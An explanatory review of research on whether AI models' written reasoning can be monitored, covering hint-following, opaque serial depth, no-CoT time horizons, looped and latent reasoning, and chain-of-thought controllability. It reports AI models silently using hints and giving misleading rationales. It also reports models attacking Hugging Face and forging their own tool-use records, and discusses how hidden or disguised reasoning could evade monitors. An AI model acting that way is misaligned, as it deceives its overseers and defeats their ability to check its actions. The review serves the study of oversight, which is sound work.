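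Scores from different hint tests are hard to compare. R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test, 59% on Chua and Evans's professor cue, and 75% in Young's test, which used more explicit hints. The choice of judge also affects the scores. When Young scored the same cases with two automatic methods, Qwen3.5-27B came seventh of the twelve models by one method, with 68%, and first by the other, with 99%. The difference between the methods is larger than either improvement between generations. But the correlation with accuracy is about the same with both methods.

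Whether readers learn that a hint swayed the model also depends on which part of the output they read. *Lie to Me* covers mainly the chain of thought, while *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares it with the final answer. In 10,506 cases where a hint swayed one of 12 open models, the model acknowledged the hint only in its chain of thought 55.4% of the time and in neither place 11.8% of the time. The final answer therefore did not acknowledge the hint in 67.2% of cases.

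A model that doesn't mention a hint may still be using its written reasoning. According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), part of the hint's effect on the answer passes through the text in such cases. For example, a model swayed by the professor might write a slanted argument for D and then rely on it. A careful reader could spot the weak argument but wouldn't know why the model made it.

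### Hints that take work to use

Most of these hints give the answer, so a model can use them in a single forward pass without writing about them. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, argues that the behaviour people worry about most, such as planning sabotage, is usually more complicated than using such a hint. METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gives the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase.

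METR paired the clues with maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then got the right answer, it had almost certainly used the clue. The model needed written reasoning to make sense of the clue in 21,272 runs, and it plausibly left out both its steps and any mention of the clue in only three of them.

METR counts a trace as faithful if it contains every major step, even if it gives the wrong source for those steps. In one of METR's invented examples, the trace does the clue's arithmetic but attributes the idea to a dream. Under a stricter standard, which requires the trace to state that the model used a clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The looser standard is enough for detecting that a model used a clue, but not for taking the model's account at face value.

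METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the problem and the reasoning, without the clue, and decide whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases, and did almost as well on clues that were easy enough to use without writing anything out. It also raised a false alarm on 3.8% of the runs that hadn't used a clue. At that rate, if only one run in a thousand used a clue, there would be about 38 false alarms for every real case.

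Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used a special prompt to get the models to use them. METR calls the prompt "rather unnatural" and acknowledges that it could have led the models to mention the clues more than they otherwise would have.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, found a similar pattern in eleven models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model graduate-level science questions it could usually answer and added hints that pointed to wrong answers. Every model followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. They measured silent following as the rate at which a model followed a hint without acknowledging it, minus the rate at which it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage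 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5.

That fall has two possible explanations, and the experiment can't separate them. A model may be unable to work out a complex hint without writing out the steps, or it may be less willing to follow a hint once it has to reason about it in writing.

A hint that is complex for one model can be simple for another. On hints that required multiplying large numbers, writing out the working raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. As models improve, more hints will become simple for them. But the models often wrote about a hint even when they could have used it silently. For every combination of model and type of hint, the rate at which the model followed a hint without mentioning it was 30% or less. Nobody had told the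 models to hide anything, so mentioning hints may be a habit that further training could remove.

Dhoot and colleagues found that such habits changed during the training of OLMo-3, an open model whose developer publishes versions from several stages. After training on worked examples, the model followed simple hints most often, but was also most likely to mention them when it did. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer some responses over others, it followed hints less often but was less likely to mention them when it did, and tended to present the hinted answer as its own conclusion. The final stage, reinforcement learning, reduced hint-following again without making the model more likely to mention the hints it followed. This is only one model family, but it shows that two models of the same size can differ in how much their written reasoning leaves out.

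### Contradictions without a hint

Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted anything. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models 4,834 pairs of questions that differed only in the order of the two things compared. In one pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model said no, explaining that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere. When they asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it usually said no again, this time explaining that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

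GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in this systematic way on 13.49% of the pairs, R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%, or two pairs. The pattern suggests that models lean towards yes or no for a type of question and then find reasons to support that answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found signs of this lean inside the network before the reasoning began. They can't rule out that different wordings lead the models to recall different facts.

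Knowing the answers makes a model look faithful on this test, but unfaithful on the test by Lanham and colleagues. A model that knows where both places are will answer both questions correctly, so it won't contradict itself. Accuracy doesn't explain every difference between models, though. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself on 1.84% of the pairs, compared with 0.45% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two were about equally accurate.

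More thinking didn't always help either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with a limit of 64,000 thinking tokens than with 1,024. On some questions, it declined to answer under the shorter limit because it lacked information, but made up reasons for a yes or no under the longer one.

### Which steps matter

Even when an answer does depend on the text, it can be hard to tell which parts of the text made the difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in the reasoning of small Qwen3 models on maths problems. They restarted the model 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and counted how often it reached its original final answer:

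importance of a step = P(same answer, starting after the step) − P(same answer, starting before it)

In one geometry problem, the model made two remarks that look equally important on the page. Its remark that it might have made an error in the problem setup had no effect on this probability, but its later remark that the error might be in the coordinates of point A raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

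Du and colleagues then had AI judges pick out the important steps from the text alone. In one model's traces, only about 2% of steps were important. The researchers calculated the highest score a judge could get given the noise in their measurements, and the best off-the-shelf judge reached about a ninth of that maximum. Specially trained judges reached roughly half of the maximum on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% on traces that ended in a right one. Larger off-the-shelf judges did better than smaller ones, but size made little difference among specially trained judges. The comparison included no people, so it isn't known whether a mathematician would do better.

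The experiment also compared models of different sizes. The model with 1.7 billion parameters was more likely than not to reach the right answer from the first step onwards in 25% of its responses, compared with 39% for the model with 8 billion. In a separate comparison on fewer problems, turning on the smaller model's thinking mode raised this share from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues interpret this as more problems being "effectively solved before the response begins".

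The measurement doesn't support that conclusion, because the model wrote new reasoning after every restart. A person who always gets long division right on paper is also likely to succeed when starting from the first line, but still needs the paper. Du and colleagues note that a step can be logically necessary and still have an importance of zero if the model would reliably produce it anyway. The higher figures show that the larger model solves more of the problems reliably, but not that it has the answer before it starts writing.

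## How much reasoning can stronger models do without writing it down?

Stronger models can do far more reasoning without writing it down than earlier ones could. Researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, when it answers immediately, completes about half of the tasks that take a person three minutes. They estimate that the figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though this is rough because Astra gets almost everything right on many of the tests. The number of steps a network can run before it produces a token still limits unwritten reasoning. That limit has risen slowly in models whose design is public, but some newer designs could raise it enormously.

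### Counting the steps

The relevant measure is serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before. A network with *L* layers has roughly *L* such steps per token. If it writes *T* tokens before answering, each token can carry a result from the last layer back to the first, so the longest chain grows to about *T* × *L*. A 100-layer network that answers at once has 100 steps. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, it has about 100,000, but still no more than 100 between one token and the next.

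Layers are a crude unit, since some do more than others and nobody has settled what counts as one. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary operations instead. They treat the network as a circuit whose gates each combine at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers then takes three steps: four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair. In general, adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* steps. The depth of a function *f* is the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes it:

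depth(*f*) = min*ᶜ* max*ᴾ* length(*P*)

Here *C* ranges over circuits of reasonable size and *P* over the paths through each circuit. The size limit rules out a lookup table of precomputed answers, which would be shallow but enormous. Opaque serial depth is the same quantity measured between points that people can read, such as tokens.

Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on that circuit's depth from the network as built, for four of Google's Gemma 3 models. The bound is 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, which is only 2.6 times as high for 27 times as many parameters.

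A formula for standard transformers explains the gap. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give it as roughly

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where *d* is the number of values the network holds for each token, *S* is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. For 100 layers, 8,192 values and 131,072 tokens, this gives 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the width of the network adds only 400, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Developers can therefore make a model much larger without making it much deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues even got a lower figure for a design with 91 billion parameters, which uses only some of them for each token, than for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The larger design had only 28 layers.

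Depth has grown slowly in open models over recent years. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 is an exception, with unusually high depth per layer because some of its components pass information from token to token inside the network. Among open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. The measure also has flaws. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because of some long chains of operations that take very little compute, which Sheffield and colleagues don't consider a real concern.

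Depth measures how much room a model has for unwritten reasoning. It doesn't measure how much of that room the model uses or the quality of the text. Sheffield and colleagues count even garbled tokens as a readable point, as long as the model first learned them from human material and nobody has repurposed them to carry another kind of data. This rule lets a developer work out the depth of a planned model before training it.

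### Problems too long for one pass

Theorists have worked out some of the problems that a transformer can't solve in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from earlier proofs that a standard transformer without intermediate text can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input gets. The class probably leaves out some simple-looking tasks:

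- following any finite-state machine, a device that changes its state with each symbol it reads
- deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links
- solving systems of linear equations

"Probably" is there because the proofs assume that certain classes of problem are different, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

How much intermediate tokens help depends on how many there are. For an input of *n* symbols, Merrill and Sabharwal show that about log *n* tokens add little, while about *n* are enough to simulate any finite-state machine. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. For an input of 1,000 symbols, ten tokens of working would hardly help, but 1,000 could. More recent theory hasn't overturned the limit on transformers without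 a chain of thought. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) concludes that essentially all known results still place them inside TC⁰.

But the limit applies to inputs of unlimited length, and real inputs are finite. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how long an input a network of a given depth could handle.

| Layers | Longest string for following a finite-state machine | Largest network for finding a route |
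|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 symbols | 128 points |
| 80 | 440,000 symbols | 2.1 billion points |

On these figures, every four extra layers double the length of the string a model can handle, and every two double the size of the network it can handle. An 80-layer model therefore has no practical limit on either problem, although in theory no fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of every size.

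The table describes what a network could do with ideal parameters, which training might not find. But in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with strings, the depth networks needed to learn the task closely matched the theory. Other problems seem to need much more depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions with uncertain results. If widely believed conjectures are true, circuits whose depth grows only as the logarithm of the input's length can't solve this problem in general. This is somewhat reassuring for supervisors worried about secret plans, though a harmful plan could still be short enough to work out within the available depth.

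### Turning hidden reasoning into minutes

Theory sets outer limits, but how much real models do within them is a matter for experiment. The usual measure is the no-CoT time horizon. Researchers collect tasks, estimate how long each takes a person, make the model answer without any written reasoning, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)*ᵏ*)

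where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the horizon.

The most extensive attempt to measure this is the 2026 study *Think Fast*. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a later piece by the same researchers, describes the method and gives the main results. The main set of tests has 31 public benchmarks on which the model answers with a single token, including school exams, competition maths, chess problems, sudoku and the detection of sabotage by other AI systems. Six more benchmarks require longer answers, such as a program. The researchers weight every benchmark equally in the fit and correct the scores for lucky guesses.

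GPT-5.5's horizon was 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Based on models released between 2019 and April 2026, the researchers' median forecast was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

### How far did Astra jump?

Astra probably passed the first of those marks within five months, and may have passed the second. To keep it from reasoning in text, the researchers set it to low effort and instructed it to give the final answer as its first token. It did so without writing any reasoning tokens.

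Astra did too well for its horizon to be estimated precisely. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so its success hardly depended on how long a task takes people. On the 31 short-answer benchmarks, the fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with a *k* of only 0.276, which implies a 65% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 35% chance on a 25-hour one. Because the curve is so flat, a small change in the data moves the horizon a long way.

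The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The table shows how much the result depends on such choices.

| Benchmarks in the fit | Best-fitting horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 31 real short-answer benchmarks | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to no useful upper limit |
| The same 31 plus ten imaginary ones | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
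| All 37 real benchmarks plus ten imaginary ones | 25 minutes | 13 minutes to 1.3 hours |
| Short-answer benchmarks that Astra had not mastered | 9 minutes | – |

They concluded that the horizon lies between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

In the comments on the post, a reader asked what justified the assumption of total failure, since the fitted curve doesn't predict it. The researchers replied that the curve isn't informative when the model has mastered so many of the tasks, and that Astra fails plenty of short puzzles. It seems unlikely that Astra could do four days' work in one step, but the number of imaginary benchmarks is arbitrary and affects the result. The median estimate is 1.6 hours with one benchmark of 32-hour tasks, but 13 minutes with twenty benchmarks whose task lengths start at one hour.

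Horizons on single benchmarks vary even more. Sixteen benchmarks gave a usable figure, from 15 seconds for a number puzzle called KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of another model's actions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the median at around 2 to 3 minutes, although the figures in its table give about 4. Comparing either number with GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes understates Astra's gain, because the median leaves out the benchmarks Astra mastered, while GPT-5.5's figure comes from a fit to the whole set.

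The plain scores are better evidence of a jump because they don't depend on a curve or imaginary tasks. Without written reasoning, Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
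| Predicting the results of software tests | 54% | 98% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Some of the gain may come from the new prompt, which helped draw out this ability and which the researchers had not used on earlier models. But a prompt alone seems unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar measurement by AISI on competition maths alone. AISI put Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. It cautioned that Astra's figure may be too high because some of the test problems may have been in its training data, a problem known as contamination. The other set of tests gives a median estimate of 24 minutes for competition maths, with an interval of 17 to 41. The two results agree, but contamination could have inflated both.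 AISI's chart includes only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't show whether Claude or Gemini models have made a similar jump.

A person may spend much of a 30-minute task on things that a network does in parallel or remembers, so a 30-minute horizon doesn't mean that Astra silently deliberates as a person would for half an hour. Hidden reasoning also doesn't add up freely over a long task. Another reader of the post argued that even 4 minutes is enough for a person to wonder about escaping and look for harmless-seeming ways to explore it, and that a model could do this repeatedly. But in an ordinary transformer, separate bouts of hidden reasoning can't become one long hidden plan unless some text, possibly innocent-looking, connects them.

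### Numbers that carry no reasoning

Some models can do more reasoning without writing it down if the prompt contains extra meaningless tokens, called filler tokens. Rows of dots did not help in Lanham and colleagues' 2023 experiment, but newer models do benefit. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, does better on maths problems when the prompt includes filler.

The researchers also tested Astra with filler, a count (1, 2, 3 and so on) added to the end of the prompt, and again allowed it no written reasoning. Without filler, it scored 77.1% on competition maths. Adding 10 numbers raised that score by 2 percentage points, 100 raised it by nearly 10, and 500 by 12, but 1,000 brought no further gain. Filler raised scores by about 4 points on graduate science questions and on a hashing task. On a numerical test of strategic scheming, however, 10 numbers lowered the score by 14 points.

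The extra tokens give the network room to do more work in parallel, because it computes something at every position and later positions can draw on the results. A reader would learn nothing about the maths from the numbers in those tokens. The longest chain of steps stays almost the same, since each token passes through the same layers. How much a model can do without writing depends on how well training has taught it to use the extra room, so two models of equal depth can differ.

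### Thinking in loops

More layers would add depth directly, but they make a model slower and more expensive to train. Recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, gets more steps from the same layers. To produce one token, such a model works as follows:

1. The first layers turn the text into activations.
2. A block of middle layers transforms the activations.
3. The output of the block goes back into the bottom of the same block, which runs again with the same parameters. This can happen several times.
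4. The last layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token.

A model with *s* first layers, *r* layers in the block and *t* last layers takes *s* + *r* × *n* + *t* steps per token if it runs the block *n* times. With 10 first layers, a block of 20 and 10 last layers, running the block once gives 40 steps, and running it four times gives 100. The model can still write a chain of thought, but it does more steps before each token.

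Geiping and colleagues built the best-known example in 2025. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), their model has 3.5 billion parameters, was trained on 800 billion tokens of text, and improved on reasoning tests when it ran up to 50 loops. At 50 loops, it used as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters. It needed no special examples of worked reasoning. But every loop takes time, and in standard implementations the memory needed for earlier tokens also grows with the number of loops.

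Latent reasoning goes further and replaces some of the written tokens. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version called Coconut, which feeds the network's last activations back in as the next input instead of using them to choose a word. The model can repeat this many times before it writes an answer.

A word commits the model to one next step, whereas a set of activations can represent several at once. Hao and colleagues found that latent reasoning let the model explore alternatives side by side and beat a written chain of thought on some logic problems that need a lot of searching. So latent reasoning may work differently from the text it replaces, and it could be hard to translate into ordinary sentences even with good tools.

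The two designs differ greatly in how much reasoning they can do without writing it down. The table uses the example of a 100-layer network that goes through 1,000 rounds of reasoning before it answers.

| Design | What passes from one round to the next | Longest chain with nothing written down |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | A token | 100 layers |
| Whole network looped four times per token | A token | 400 layers |
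| Latent reasoning | Activations | 100,000 layers |

Deciding whether a design belongs in the last row can take judgement. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if people can't read the intermediate drafts, but only 1.1 times if they can.

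### The dispute over Astra

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported at the start of September 2026, a few days before Astra came out, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called it "potentially reckless" (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). Wildeford pointed out that several OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face on their own in July, and that investigators had pieced together what happened largely from the models' chains of thought.

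Some of the alarm came from confusing the two designs. Kahn writes that a looped transformer's only output in natural language is the final answer. That would be true of a model that did all its reasoning in activations, but a looped model can write as long a chain of thought as any other. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

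Pachocki answered within hours that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting harder, but for reasons that did not depend on architecture. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' 2025 position paper, which asked developers to assess and report how well people can monitor their models.

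The statement was reassuring because it ruled out anything like the last row of the table. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from it that Astra runs three or four loops, and relays the argument that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model. But the statement is hard to check, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a model whose design is public. GPT-4 is also old, and later models may have been shallower, so Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it.

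*Think Fast* estimates from open models that 1.3 times as many layers is enough to double the no-CoT horizon. If that held for Astra, doubling its depth would double the horizon about 2.6 times, making it roughly six times as long. That is about the ratio between GPT-5.5's 3 minutes and the 19 minutes in the fit with imaginary benchmarks. The match is weak evidence that depth explains the gain, because the researchers aren't confident in the 1.3 figure, loops reuse the same parameters and so probably help less than new layers, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the depth doubled. OpenAI attributes the gain to better pretraining and general capability. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear but think greater depth could have contributed significantly.

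Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a limit on depth offers much protection. Experts on circuits told him that such a limit has to be very low to rule out much, and that a bound in the hundreds is "a fake bound". Merrill and Sabharwal's figures also suggest this, since 80 layers are enough for strings of 440,000 symbols.

People also disagree about how to count serial operations. The researcher Fabien Roger once proposed that a model relies mainly on text if no more than 100,000 serial operations can happen without readable output. Roger counts about 400 in one pass of GPT-3, so this limit would allow 250 passes. Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives about 8,000 per pass, which would allow only 12.

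Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, raised a different objection, that the number of loops might be adjustable after training. Nobody can add layers to an ordinary model after training, but a developer can train a looped model with few loops and perhaps run it with many. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could easily deploy Astra with much greater depth, whether Astra's hidden reasoning was already above the earlier trend, and whether the design made it natural to go much deeper next time. The horizon estimates suggest that Astra's hidden reasoning was above the trend, but the other two questions remain open.

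Published experiments, all on models much smaller than Astra, give some reason to think that the number of loops can't be raised very far. Geiping and colleagues' model worked with as many as 64 loops, twice its average in training. But according to a research survey that Claude Fable wrote for *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, other small models got worse after three to six loops unless their designers took special measures. Larger looped models have used fewer loops. Ouro used four, and Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters and was the largest as of July 2026, used two. The evidence is also mixed on whether looping uses computing power efficiently. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, while the survey describes a long-standing finding that, for the same computing power, extra parameters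 improve a model more than extra loops do.

The dangerous level of depth depends on what a model would have to work out in secret. The same post's author used to think it would take a great deal of depth, but changed their mind after the Hugging Face attack, in which the models faked records of their own tool use. A model that can forge those records doesn't need to plan a whole escape in one pass, because it can use the forgery to hide later steps. The author doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough to devise a reliable way to do this, but thinks that ten or twenty times might be. Another researcher, Joey Yudelson, estimated that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in a standard set of sabotage tests. On that estimate, the ability to evade monitors grows much more slowly with depth than puzzle-solving ability.

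## Are stronger models better at shaping or disguising their reasoning text?

The newest models are much better than earlier ones at shaping their reasoning text on request, but tests have not found one that can disguise a long piece of reasoning as something else. As of March 2026, none of the leading models OpenAI had tested followed instructions about their chain of thought more than 15.4% of the time. By September, GPT-6 Astra followed them in 60.9% of its medium-length chains of thought. But a model may not need to disguise its reasoning, because readable reasoning can still leave out the purpose of the work.

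### Why control is not enough for a hidden message

Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability is how often a model can obey an instruction about the form or content of its reasoning text, such as to use only lowercase or avoid a certain word. Steganographic reasoning is reasoning hidden inside text that appears to say something else. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* traces the word "steganography" to computer security, where it means hiding a message in an innocent-looking image, recording or text.

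A model can have a lot of control over its reasoning text and still be unable to hide any reasoning in it. For example, a large model told to write about the weather while solving the baker's problem could do so and still answer 6, because the three steps fit in one forward pass. Its remarks about the weather would contain no hidden reasoning.

If a problem is too long for one pass, though, the model has to store intermediate results in the text. If the text must also look like a weather report, its wording has to record the 48 in a way that lets a later pass recover it before subtracting. That takes a code, a consistent rule for turning results into innocent words and back. In ordinary steganography, the sender and receiver agree on the code beforehand. A model is both sender and receiver, but it still needs the rule. It also has to apply the rule at every step while solving the problem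 and keeping the cover story plausible. Being able to write in lowercase on request doesn't give a model these abilities.

A test of steganographic reasoning therefore has to check several things. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) separately measures whether the text encodes the hidden content correctly, whether the model gets the hidden task right, and whether a monitor notices.

### The low scores of March 2026

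OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a graduate science question or a software bug, with one instruction about the chain of thought. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that obey the instruction.

The 13 reasoning models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They generally understood the instructions. Often a model wrote in its chain of thought that it was breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. In a research note for METR, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) describes a case where GPT-OSS-120B had to reason in French about a simple maths problem. The model wrote that it should be using French, but didn't do so.

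*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) points out that the same models readily follow such instructions in their final answers. The low scores therefore reflect something particular to the reasoning text. OpenAI considered the low scores good news, since a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase probably can't remove evidence of a plan from it either. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly.

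In two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning text, although the gain tapered off among the largest. But control fell when models thought for longer and when they were trained with reinforcement learning. One small OLMo-3 model lost more than 90% of its control score during training on maths problems.

Simple arithmetic may explain part of the fall with longer thinking. If a model obeys the instruction in each sentence with probability *q*, and slips are independent, then it obeys throughout a chain of *n* sentences with probability

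*P* = *qⁿ*

With *q* at 98%, a chain of 10 sentences succeeds 82% of the time and a chain of 100 sentences only 13% of the time. A model that thinks for longer can therefore score worse even if it controls each sentence just as well.

Real slips aren't independent, and many come at the very start of the reasoning. Van Deventer and colleagues found that two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, began almost every chain of thought with "Okay". The word had a probability above 98% whether or not the model was told to write differently. Compliance rose considerably once the models got past this opening. Scores like those from March may therefore understate how much control a model has later in its text, where that control would matter more to a supervisor.

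The low scores were also easy to raise. Nishimura-Gasparian gave four open models extra training on 240 examples each, then tested them on different instructions. Their average score rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. No developer is likely to train for this on purpose, but Nishimura-Gasparian thinks small changes to ordinary training could have a similar effect by accident. One of the retrained models followed the instruction to put the word "meow" between its other words, but did no coherent reasoning.

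### The jump to Astra

Scores had been rising among OpenAI's models before Astra. For the newest ones, OpenAI compared chains of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens, so that a model wouldn't gain just by writing less. AISI also ran its own test on the two latest models.

| Model | CoT-Control, chains of any length | CoT-Control, 750 to 1,250 tokens | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | – | – |
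| GPT-5.1 | 6.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | – | 1.7% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 16.1% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 60.9% | 93% |

The figures are comparable only within a column, so the 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking doesn't mean it had less control than GPT-5.2. Within each column, every newer model scored higher than the one before.

The all-or-nothing scoring may exaggerate how sudden the jump was. If a chain in the middle column has about 50 sentences, the formula above implies that GPT-5.5 Thinking slipped in about 8% of its sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol in 4% and Astra in 1%, which would be a fairly steady improvement. The improvement still matters for oversight, because a single slip may be all that exposes a model, and Astra completes most chains of this length without one.

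OpenAI found the increase in all three question sets and for all eight types of instruction. Astra's control also grew during reinforcement learning, whereas the small OLMo-3 model's had collapsed, and OpenAI is still investigating why. Astra's control still fell substantially over longer stretches of reasoning in AISI's test, which matches part of the earlier pattern.

Claude models show a less regular trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports that on the same kind of test, Mythos 5.1 had more control over its reasoning text than any earlier Claude model except Claude Mythos Preview. Control has not risen with every release, since Mythos Preview is older than several of the models that scored below Mythos 5.1. Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the newer model is harder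 to monitor. It also ran the test with a second prompt, from AISI, under which earlier Claude models had shown more control than under OpenAI's original prompt. Differences in prompting may help to explain why AISI's scores for OpenAI's models are so much higher than OpenAI's own.

Open-weight models can also have high control over their reasoning text. GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, averaged 50.0% on Van Deventer and colleagues' tests, compared with 7.8% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for OLMo-3.1-32B. These results are consistent with the link between size and control, although the three models also differ in many other ways. The tests gave partial credit and used mostly easy questions, so the 50.0% can't be compared with Astra's figures.

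### What the instructions ask for

Two of OpenAI's examples show that chains of thought with the same score can differ widely in how easy they are to read. In one, the models had to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 Thinking spent much of its chain of thought discussing whether to comply, then didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol switched to symbols. Astra complied from the first letter and set out its working in text that is ugly but easy to follow.

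In the other example, Astra was asked which official had a certain nickname and told to think about anything else. It described a quiet room with sunlight on a wooden desk, then gave the right answer. Both of its chains count as full compliance, but a supervisor can check only the physics, because the other chain contains nothing about the nickname. Astra presumably remembered the name, so its description of the room didn't need to contain coded reasoning.

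Leaving things out seems to be a different skill from adding or restyling them. Van Deventer and colleagues compared 12 models on eight instructions. Models that were good at one kind of adding or restyling, such as numbering their sentences or writing in Spanish, tended to be good at the others (an average correlation of 0.61). Models that could avoid a given word could usually also avoid the first person (0.74). But the average correlation between the two kinds of skill was −0.29, so models that were good at adding or restyling were, if anything, slightly worse at leaving things out.

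The distinction between adding or restyling text and omitting it may matter for monitoring. In one test, a monitor read the chain of thought and tried to identify which theorems the model had used on a physics problem. Monitors did better with models that were good at adding and restyling (correlations from 0.29 to 0.74) and worse with models that were good at omission (−0.55 and −0.37). Other monitoring tests gave weak or mixed results, and twelve models are too few to settle the question. Still, an average over all the instructions could rise because models got better at writing in capitals, which wouldn't worry a supervisor much. That can't be the whole explanation for Astra, whose scores rose on every type of instruction.

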